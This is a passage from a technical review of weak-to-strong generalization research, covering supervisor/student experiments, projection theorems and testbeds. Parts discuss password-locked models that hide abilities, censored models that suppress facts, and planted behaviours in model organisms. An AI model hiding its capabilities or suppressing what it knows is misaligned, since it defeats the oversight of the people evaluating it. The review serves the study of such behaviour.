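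EleutherAI proposed a Bayesian account of why a student might not copy its supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor's labels are better evidence for the supervisor's own heuristics than for the truth, since the heuristics fit the labels perfectly. But pre-training may have given the student a prior that favours the truth strongly enough to outweigh this evidence.

The team first repeated the basic experiment on 25 language datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. All the models were nearly perfect on four datasets, and the student outperformed its supervisor on the other 21.

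If the prior favours the truth, then making the student rely on it more should increase the gain. EleutherAI tried this in several ways:

- The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
- Extra terms in the loss rewarded the student for being confident, or training skipped the examples where it was already confident. None of these changes was convincingly better than the ordinary loss.
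- Simple classifiers on the student's original activations learned from the supervisor's labels. The team used their predictions directly, as replacement labels, or to remove the 10% of examples where they disagreed most with the supervisor. All three usually did worse than ordinary training.

One of the confidence terms came close to showing a benefit, with better results on 16 of 21 datasets. A sign test on that count gives a one-sided $p$ of about 0.013. EleutherAI's tests, which also account for the size of the differences, gave $p$-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the harm on the few datasets where the term made results worse must have been fairly large. The term was also the best of several methods, which makes it more likely that it succeeded by chance.

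EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. That would explain the negative results without contradicting the Bayesian account, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because nobody had measured Llama 3's knowledge beforehand and the ceiling again came from training on true labels. The prior might also favour something other than the truth. The team notes that with enough rounds of relabelling, the student might drift to whatever function is most natural for it, even one unrelated to the task.

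Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, considered the question in terms of label cost. They used the same two models on similar tasks and assumed that a supervisor label costs a tenth as much as a correct one. They trained the student on supervisor labels, then on correct ones.

| Budget, in correct labels | Best accuracy | Share of labels from the supervisor |
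|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Accuracy kept rising as the number of correct labels grew. If the supervisor's labels only had to point to knowledge that the 8-billion-parameter student already held, a few hundred of them should have been enough, and correct labels should then have added little. Either the correct labels taught the student something new, or its knowledge was hard to bring out. Larger models needed fewer examples. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 256 correct examples brought out most of the knowledge of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 but did not reliably do so for the smaller model. Mallen and Belrose add that pre-training text covers most benchmark skills well, so the results may differ for skills that are rare in that text.

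### A concept the student can already follow

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, first circulated in 2024, make the assumption of existing knowledge explicit. They treat the strong model as a mixture of latent concepts, such as personas or ways of explaining things:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k \alpha_k\,P(y \mid x, k).$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight the model initially gives to concept $k$. The target is one of these concepts, $k^*$. The supervisor follows it but makes mistakes. In the mathematical version, each concept is a linear function, and the concepts' coefficient vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

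Somerstep and colleagues prove that plain training on a biased supervisor's labels, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, cannot reach the target. The student ends up at a weighted average of the supervisor's function and the original model's, and their errors don't cancel. The student can still get closer to the target than either of them. For example, suppose there are two equally weighted concepts, and the supervisor's vector also has length 1 and has a correlation of 0.8 with the right one. The squared distance from the target is then 0.40 for the supervisor, 0.50 for the original model, and 0.27 for the student with the best penalty.

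Their alternative is to put some of the supervisor's examples in the strong model's prompt, have it write new labels for the remaining questions, and fine-tune it on those labels. The examples only need to show which concept is wanted, and the strong model supplies the content. In the theory, the error from choosing the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. If the supervisor's correlation with the right concept falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the bound requires four times as many examples for the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the strong model already contains the exact target concept and that the examples are independent.

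One experiment separates what the student has to learn from what it already knows. Four small models answered questions in the style of a pirate, often with factual errors, and the students, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, learned from these answers. GPT-4o graded style and content separately. The student's content score before training shows how good its content could be, so a lower score afterward means it lost an ability it already had.

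Plain training taught the style but substantially lowered the content score, and worse labels lowered it more. One student, asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", replied in character that it would be instructing the user and offered no rhymes. This looks more like adopting a lower standard of answer than copying a particular mistake. With the relabelling method, the content score stayed close to its original level.

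The team also tried Burns and colleagues' bootstrapping method, in which the supervisor trains an intermediate model that then trains the strongest one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4o-mini scored 2.9 to 5.3 out of 10 for content after bootstrapping, depending on the supervisor, and 7.1 to 7.6 after relabelling. Bootstrapping produced a stronger pirate style than relabelling with three of the four supervisors, though in one case by only 0.02 points.

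In mathematics, plain training often made GPT-3.5-Turbo substantially worse, while training on relabelled data improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from the relabelled data.

Somerstep and colleagues conclude that a student should count as a case of weak-to-strong generalization only if it beats the untouched strong model, and not just its supervisor. This is a sensible standard for chat models that already show the ability being tested. A password-locked model without its password starts at about the level of a weak model, so the two standards are nearly the same there. The pirate experiment shows that plain training can do damage even when the student already holds the target concept. It does little to test whether students generally hold that concept, because these models could obviously already imitate a pirate and answer factual questions.

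### Planted and naturally acquired knowledge

The main objection to these testbeds is that a model may store what it learns in a short fine-tuning run differently from what it learns in pre-training, so a method that recovers planted knowledge might fail on natural knowledge. In the quirky models, this objection applies more to Bob's wrong rules and the link between names and answers, which came from fine-tuning. The models probably learned which hemisphere a city is in during pre-training.

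Mallen and colleagues reply that they changed the models as little as possible, by training only a small set of added weights. They concede that this probably still overwrote some of the model's natural circuitry. The model also did not have to fit the planted knowledge alongside large amounts of other knowledge, as it would in pre-training. A model may have room for Alice's and Bob's answers in every context, but hardly for the answers of every person it has read about.

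They also repeated the experiment while training all the weights. The best probe then recovered 69% of the gap from easy to hard questions, compared with 76% when they trained only the added weights. The difference between average activations recovered 57%, compared with 68%. Both versions used the same questions and answers, so the training method affected how easily a probe could read the truth.

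Greenblatt and colleagues compared small models locked from the start of training with ones locked later by fine-tuning, on a task that applied a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the same performance, though still few. The unexplained recovery from uninformative demonstrations appeared only in the models locked later, a finding the team considers preliminary. Both results suggest that concealment added by fine-tuning is easier to undo.

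The hidden ability may also be unusually prominent. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the tasks well when given the password, and they acknowledge that this could make the ability easier to bring out than a natural one. Arcadia Alignment's 2026 research note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* gives an example from some 14-billion-parameter models that had learned planted behaviours from documents about a fictional AI system. Of 18,584 completions from these models, 15.2% mentioned the system or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these mentions, 41% had no connection to the prompt.

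The note also reports that models with planted behaviours follow instructions less well than the originals. Commenters disputed how much this matters, because some of the models had been trained to play characters that would not be expected to follow precise instructions. The unprompted mentions of planted material are better evidence for the objection, because ordinary knowledge would not come up in those contexts.

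In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic comparison of training methods. They used seven methods to plant false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines in small language models. Within each group of models, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the behaviour about equally often. Even so, tools for reading activations varied greatly in how well they detected it. Detection was often hardest when the team had mixed the planted data into the model's original training, which is closer to how a model would acquire a behaviour naturally. It was generally harder still when a clean model had learned the behaviour from another model's outputs.

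These tools search for an unknown behaviour, often in text that has nothing to do with it. Mallen and colleagues' probes had an easier problem, because they had labelled examples of the task they were tested on. The comparison therefore shows that results can depend heavily on how researchers plant a behaviour. It doesn't show how much the recovery rates for quirky or password-locked models would change with a different planting method.

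Another way to answer the objection is to study knowledge that nobody planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Qwen3 models, which their developer trained to censor politically sensitive topics. They often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently hold at least some of the facts.

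Fine-tuning the models on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects made them more truthful about the censored ones. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements also detected false answers well. They were about as accurate as asking the censored model to judge its own answers, which came close to the judgements of an uncensored model. So probing activations and training for honesty on other subjects can both work outside models whose knowledge or errors were planted deliberately. But no method removed all the false answers. The list of more than 1,500 facts came from a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, so when a Qwen3 model leaves out a fact even after honesty training, it is unclear whether the model is still suppressing the fact or never learned it.

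## How far the findings carry over to pretrained language models

Predictions from a synthetic testbed can match a real model's behavior in direction, order or numerical value, with each level more demanding than the last. A theory matches in direction if, for example, it predicts that students improve with more pre-training and they do. It matches in order if it correctly predicts which of several supervisors will produce the best student. It matches in value if, for example, it predicts an error of 0.90 and the measured error is 0.90. In the fully synthetic testbeds, theory and simulation often agreed in value. On pretrained models, the predictions mostly match in direction, sometimes in order and rarely in value.

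### Misfit on molecules and essays

Charikar and colleagues tested their projection theorem on natural data as well as on random networks. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained for 100 passes over molecules written as strings of characters. The supervisors were 2-layer transformers with hidden sizes (the number of features per token) from 8 to 96, pretrained for only 2 passes over the same data. The researchers froze each model's representations and fitted a linear function on top to predict a physical property of a molecule. The setup therefore satisfies the theorem's premises, except that labels were limited and nobody knew whether MolBERT's features could express the property.

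According to the theorem, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The table compares this limit with the student's actual error on Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The figures are averages over three splits of the data, and the last column is the difference between the other two.

| Supervisor's hidden size | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Student's error | Excess |
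|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

All eight students' errors exceed the limit, so the idealised theorem does not hold numerically here. By the algebra of the projection argument, the excess equals $2E[(w-s)(y-s)]$. It is positive when the truth tends to lie on the supervisor's side of the student's prediction. The excess is mostly larger for the larger supervisors, whose labels probably contain more correct information that the student fails to learn. As a result, the limit varies more between supervisors than the students' errors do, by 0.30 from best to worst compared with 0.17.

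The order of the students carries over better. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the student with the lowest limit, which on Lipop is also the best student. The full ranking has 3 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order (24 and 48, 32 and 64, 12 and 16). The students' errors in each of these pairs differ by less than 0.014, which is within the variation between splits.

The rule does worse on two other datasets, ESOL (solubility in water) and FreeSolv (the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves in water). On ESOL, the limit is negative for four of the eight supervisors, although a squared error can't be negative. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the error terms in their relaxed theorem are not negligible there. We can also compare their rule with simply ranking the supervisors by size.

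| Dataset | Pairs misordered by the limit | Pairs misordered by size | Student chosen by the limit | Student chosen by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 3 of 28 | 6 of 28 | Best | Best |
| ESOL | 7 of 28 | 3 of 28 | Best | Best |
| FreeSolv | 9 of 28 | 2 of 28 | Fourth best | Third best |

Across the three datasets, size gives a better ranking than the limit and needs no labels. Calculating the limit requires the supervisor's error on true labels, and anyone who has those labels could score the students directly. Size has an advantage here because all the supervisors had the same amount of pre-training.

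Charikar and colleagues also ran two tests on language. In the first, a 110-million-parameter BERT model learned from miniature BERT models to grade the grammar, vocabulary and four other qualities of essays by school students learning English. In the second, the large version of the French model CamemBERT learned from eight supervisors to score reviews of public services. Gain and misfit largely followed the same trend as on the molecules. The paper reports these results only as plots, so they support the direction the theorem predicts, but the excess can't be calculated from them in the same way.

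### Language models at different stages of pre-training

In simulations by Yao and colleagues, a student fails if it has too little useful pre-training and succeeds if its pre-training lines up with the task. Yao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, each used as a separate student. The supervisors were smaller models, such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The students had to identify which of two chatbot replies was preferred, using one dataset about helpfulness (HH-RLHF) and one about harmlessness (CAI-Harmless). They trained for one pass on 4,000 examples labeled by the supervisor and were tested on another 4,000. Yao and colleagues ran the experiments with five random seeds.

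Weak-to-strong generalization was essentially absent in the first 15 or so Pythia checkpoints. Accuracy then rose, passed the supervisor's and levelled off, though it continued to fluctuate. Both models showed this pattern on both datasets.

The early failures are real but unsurprising. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints very frequently at the start of pre-training, so the first 15 cover less than 3% of it. At that stage the "strong" student is nearly untrained, while its supervisor is fully pretrained. Almost any theory predicts that such a student will do worse than its supervisor. The same happened with Charikar and colleagues' random networks when the larger one had too little pre-training data.

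Yao and colleagues connect the plateau with the limit that the supervisor's bias sets in their theorem, but it seems more likely that the models' features had stopped getting better for these tasks. The theorem's limit applies as the number of fine-tuning steps grows, whereas the plateau appears as pre-training continues, with fine-tuning fixed at one pass. In the paper's simulation, better alignment kept bringing the student closer to the truth, with no plateau. Linear classifiers trained on true labels also stopped improving partway through pre-training, which the supervisor's mistakes can't explain.

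The accuracy of these linear classifiers is the closest the study comes to measuring alignment. The table compares how well classifier accuracy and evaluation loss (a standard measure of how well a model predicts text) tracked the students' accuracy.

| Student and dataset | $R^2$ with linear classifier | $R^2$ with evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
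| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The classifier is clearly the better predictor in three cases, and in the fourth the two predict about equally well. However, these correlations cover only the first 50 checkpoints of each model, which include the steep initial rise. Two quantities that both start near chance and then climb will correlate strongly regardless of how they are related. For OLMo on harmlessness, an $R^2$ of 0.56 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.75, but the rank correlation is only 0.39. We would expect this gap if a group of early failures and a group of later successes produced most of the fit, with little agreement in order within each group.

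It is also unclear whether the students were fine-tuned. The paper says they were, but it also says that the reported accuracy comes from a linear function on a frozen model. If the models were frozen, each student was a linear classifier. The correlation would then compare two linear classifiers on the same checkpoint, one trained on supervisor labels and one on true labels, so a close match would not be surprising.

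The language model results match the simulation in direction, but the experiment doesn't test the theorem's four conditions. Nobody knows the strength or alignment of the main pre-training direction for Pythia or OLMo. The study could more easily have tested the conditions on the supervisor and the learning rate by training one checkpoint with several supervisors or several learning rates, but it kept both fixed for each model and dataset.

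### Estimated overlap in language datasets

Shin and colleagues came closer to an intervention by changing the student's training data. In their theory, weak-to-strong generalization comes from overlapping examples, which contain both an easy and a hard pattern. They used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 19 language datasets, training only a linear classifier on the student's features. They used a detection algorithm to sort the examples into easy-only, hard-only and overlapping, then built training sets of equal size in which the share of detected overlapping examples ranged from 0% to 100%.

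The estimated overlap density varied widely. It was 77% on Amazon Polarity (positive and negative product reviews) but 13% on PAWS, which asks whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing. Students generally did better as the share of detected overlap rose, and on some datasets they approached their strong ceiling.

This agrees in direction with the synthetic experiment, but label quality could also explain it. The algorithm classifies an example as hard-only when the supervisor's confidence is low, and low-confidence labels are more often wrong. Hard-only examples made up most of the pool outside the overlap group on 15 of the 19 datasets, and 90% of it on HH-RLHF, so raising the overlap share usually removed many low-confidence labels. In the synthetic data, replacing overlapping examples with hard-only ones also did far more damage than replacing them with easy-only ones.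 Comparing overlapping with easy-only examples of equal label accuracy would separate the two explanations.

The three regimes from the synthetic experiment are harder to test on real data. Shin and colleagues define the low regime as having too few overlapping examples or too much noise in detecting them. If more detected overlap doesn't help on some dataset, either problem could explain the result under the theory. In the simulation, the experimenter knows which examples overlap and can tell the two problems apart.

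Another experiment tested whether the detected examples matter only to the model that helped find them. In a separate set of tasks with rule-based supervisors, a small neural network was used to detect overlap, and the result was used to train XGBoost, a decision-tree method. The trend was similar, so the algorithm picks out something useful about the data, though this could be overlap or just reliable labels.

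### Predicting the student's error from representations

The best evidence for agreement in order comes from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which derives a measure from the features of both models without using any labels. For $n$ inputs, let $K$ be the table of inner products between their features, divided by $n$. The matrix

$$P = K(K+\beta I)^{-1}$$

then describes which patterns of labels a model can learn on those inputs. It keeps patterns that the features express strongly and shrinks the others, with $\beta$ controlling how much. With one such matrix for the supervisor and one for the student, the theorem says that the average squared difference between the student and its strong ceiling is approximately

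$$\frac{1}{n}\left\|P_s(I-P_w)\,y\right\|^2.$$

Read from right to left, the expression starts with the true labels $y$, removes whatever the supervisor can learn, and keeps the part of the remainder that the student can learn. The result is the part of the supervisor's error that reaches the student.

The formula still contains $y$, so the paper replaces it with a worst case over all possible labels, which is the operator norm $\|P_s(I-P_w)\|$. This discards a lot of information. Suppose the student receives two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1, and the supervisor receives only $x_1$. With almost no shrinkage, the norm is 1 whether the concept is $x_1$, where the student matches its ceiling exactly, or $x_2$, where the squared difference is 1. Without shrinkage, the norm is 1 whenever the student has more usable directions than its supervisor, so the setting of $\beta$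 determines whether the measure distinguishes between supervisors.

The experiments kept the student fixed and changed the supervisor:

- MolBERT learned from 150 small transformers of different sizes and amounts of pre-training, on the same three molecular datasets that Charikar and colleagues used.
- NV-Embed-v2, a model that turns text into features, learned moral judgements from 22 other models of its kind.
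- Qwen-7B learned science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension from 28 smaller language models, with all its weights trained.

In all three, the measure correlated strongly with the student's error and predicted that error better than the supervisor's size did. Some small molecular supervisors with longer pre-training produced better students than larger ones pre-trained for less time. Among the smaller language model supervisors, the number of features was only weakly related to the student's error on reading comprehension, while the measure still tracked it.

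The Qwen result is the most surprising because the theory assumes squared error and a frozen representation, and the experiment had neither. But it also required the most ad hoc choices. The team used the pretrained model's activations from all layers as its representation after finding that the last layer alone gave worse results. They also had to set $\beta$ and a cut-off for discarding minor features. If someone chooses these values by checking which ones best predict students' errors, the method needs true labels after all.

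The measure ranks supervisors by their students' error, but it doesn't predict how large that error will be or how much the student will gain over its supervisor. Better supervisors usually produce better students, so a measure of supervisor quality could produce the right ranking even if it captured nothing about how the two models interact. Comparing the measure with the supervisor's accuracy would be a harder test than comparing it with the supervisor's size.

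### Mistakes that supervisor and student share

Most of the synthetic designs make the supervisor's mistakes unrelated to the student's own weaknesses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how related they are in real language models. Two accurate models will often be right on the same questions by chance, so the measure corrects for this:

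$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

In the simplest version of $\kappa$, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by using the probabilities the models give to each answer, and by not counting two different wrong answers as agreement.

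"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained every pair on 15 language tasks. Before training, the similarity between the supervisor and the untrained student was measured with $\kappa$. The more similar the two were, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation was −0.35.

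That drop matters because Goel and colleagues measure improvement from the student's own starting accuracy, not from the supervisor's. A student that begins near chance on a task will have little in common with its supervisor and plenty of room to improve. The raw correlation corresponds to 72% of the variance in improvement, but after the correction, similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variance. This still supports the idea that shared mistakes reduce the benefit, but much more weakly. The study is also correlational, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without harming its abilities.

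On average, students had 75.1% accuracy before training and 82.5% after, while their supervisors had 79.2%. The strong ceiling was 86.3%, so the students recovered a little under half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Goel and colleagues also found that the students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the ceiling got right, and 42.2% of those that only the supervisor got right.

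They attribute the second figure entirely to knowledge that the student gained from its supervisor. Part of it could instead arise because two training runs of the same model make somewhat different mistakes, so a second student trained on true labels would also get some of the ceiling's wrong answers right. But 42.2% is high enough to suggest that the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit. A student that got right everything that either the ceiling or the supervisor got right would reach 89.2%.

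The problem may be growing. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers with similar accuracy.

In the simulated pre-training model, a student that starts at a correlation of 0.4 with the truth can get at most 9% closer to it than a supervisor at 0.5 if their errors are unrelated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same calculation gives a limit of less than 2%. This correlation is not on the same scale as $\kappa$, so the figures don't translate directly to language models, but they show that a testbed with unrelated errors can greatly overstate the gain.

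### The case against transfer

A result in the direction a theory predicts is weak evidence for that theory, because many theories make the same prediction. For instance, realizability, pre-training alignment and expansion all suggest that a better-trained student will do better. Predictions about how students will rank rule out more possible results, but the measures used to make them have to be tested against simple alternatives such as model size.

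On real models, researchers also have to replace each planted quantity with something they can measure, and other things affect that measurement.

| Planted quantity | Stand-in on real models | What else affects the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| How well the student can express the concept | Strong ceiling's error | Limited data, wrong labels, poor optimisation |
| Alignment of pre-training with the task | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Anything else that improves during pre-training |
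| Overlap density | Supervisor's confidence and similarity of features | Accuracy of the supervisor's labels |
| Directions that only the student has | Activations of both models | Choice of layers, cut-off and shrinkage |
| Errors that both models share | Agreement beyond chance | How well the untrained student already does the task |

Nobody knows the true representation for molecules, so if a prediction fails, it is hard to tell why. The excess on Lipop could mean that MolBERT's features can't express the property, that the student had too few labels, or both. With a random network as the true representation, the experimenter could calculate how much each contributed.

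Another common objection, that text is not Gaussian, applies much more to some results than to others. The projection theorem assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed. The formulas for random-feature models assume particular distributions, yet Wu and colleagues' formulas still tracked errors on handwritten digits once they had estimated the necessary quantities. The objection applies more strongly to the simulated pre-training model, where pre-training consists of finding one direction of high variance and the difficulty of the concept depends on a calculation for normally distributed inputs. A language model learns many features at once by predicting text.

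Scale is another reason the findings may not carry over. The largest student in these experiments on real models had about 9 billion parameters, and the largest in Charikar and colleagues' language tests had 335 million. The motivating case is a student whose work people can't fully check, so the true labels used in all of these comparisons would be unavailable.

### The case for testbeds

A testbed doesn't have to resemble a language model to refute a claim about all students, because one student that violates the claim is enough, however artificial that student is. A planted concept with two kinds of input refuted Yao, Yang and colleagues' bound on calibration error in this way. A counterexample also refuted the idea that a larger misfit always means a better student. Such a counterexample shows that nobody can rely on the claim without further conditions, but not that the claim usually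 fails for language models.

Researchers can also use a testbed to find which condition a result depends on, then look for that condition in real models. Mulgund and Pabbaraju did this for realizability when they scored students against the strong ceiling's predictions. The same check would work for the molecules. If the excess on Lipop disappeared when MolBERT's students were scored this way, MolBERT's features would be the cause. Any excess that remained would have to come from limited labels or incomplete training.

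The third use is to calibrate an estimator before anyone applies it to a real model. Shin and colleagues took a first step with their noise experiment, which showed which detection errors are harmful, but they didn't measure how often their detector makes them. Measuring that on the same Gaussian data would help only a little, because the detector's theoretical guarantee gets weaker as the number of dimensions grows, and those inputs had 40 dimensions while Llama 3 8B has 4,096 features.

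A semi-synthetic test would be more relevant. Researchers could add to real texts a pattern that the student can recognise but the supervisor can't, run the detector on the student's actual features, and count how many of the altered texts it finds. For the representation-based measure, random linear functions of a real model's features could serve as planted concepts. Researchers could choose $\beta$ and the cut-off on those concepts, then keep both fixed for the natural tasks, so that no true labels from those tasks influenced the prediction. Either method could still mislead if the planted patterns were much easier to find than natural ones, so it would be worth planting patterns of varying strength.
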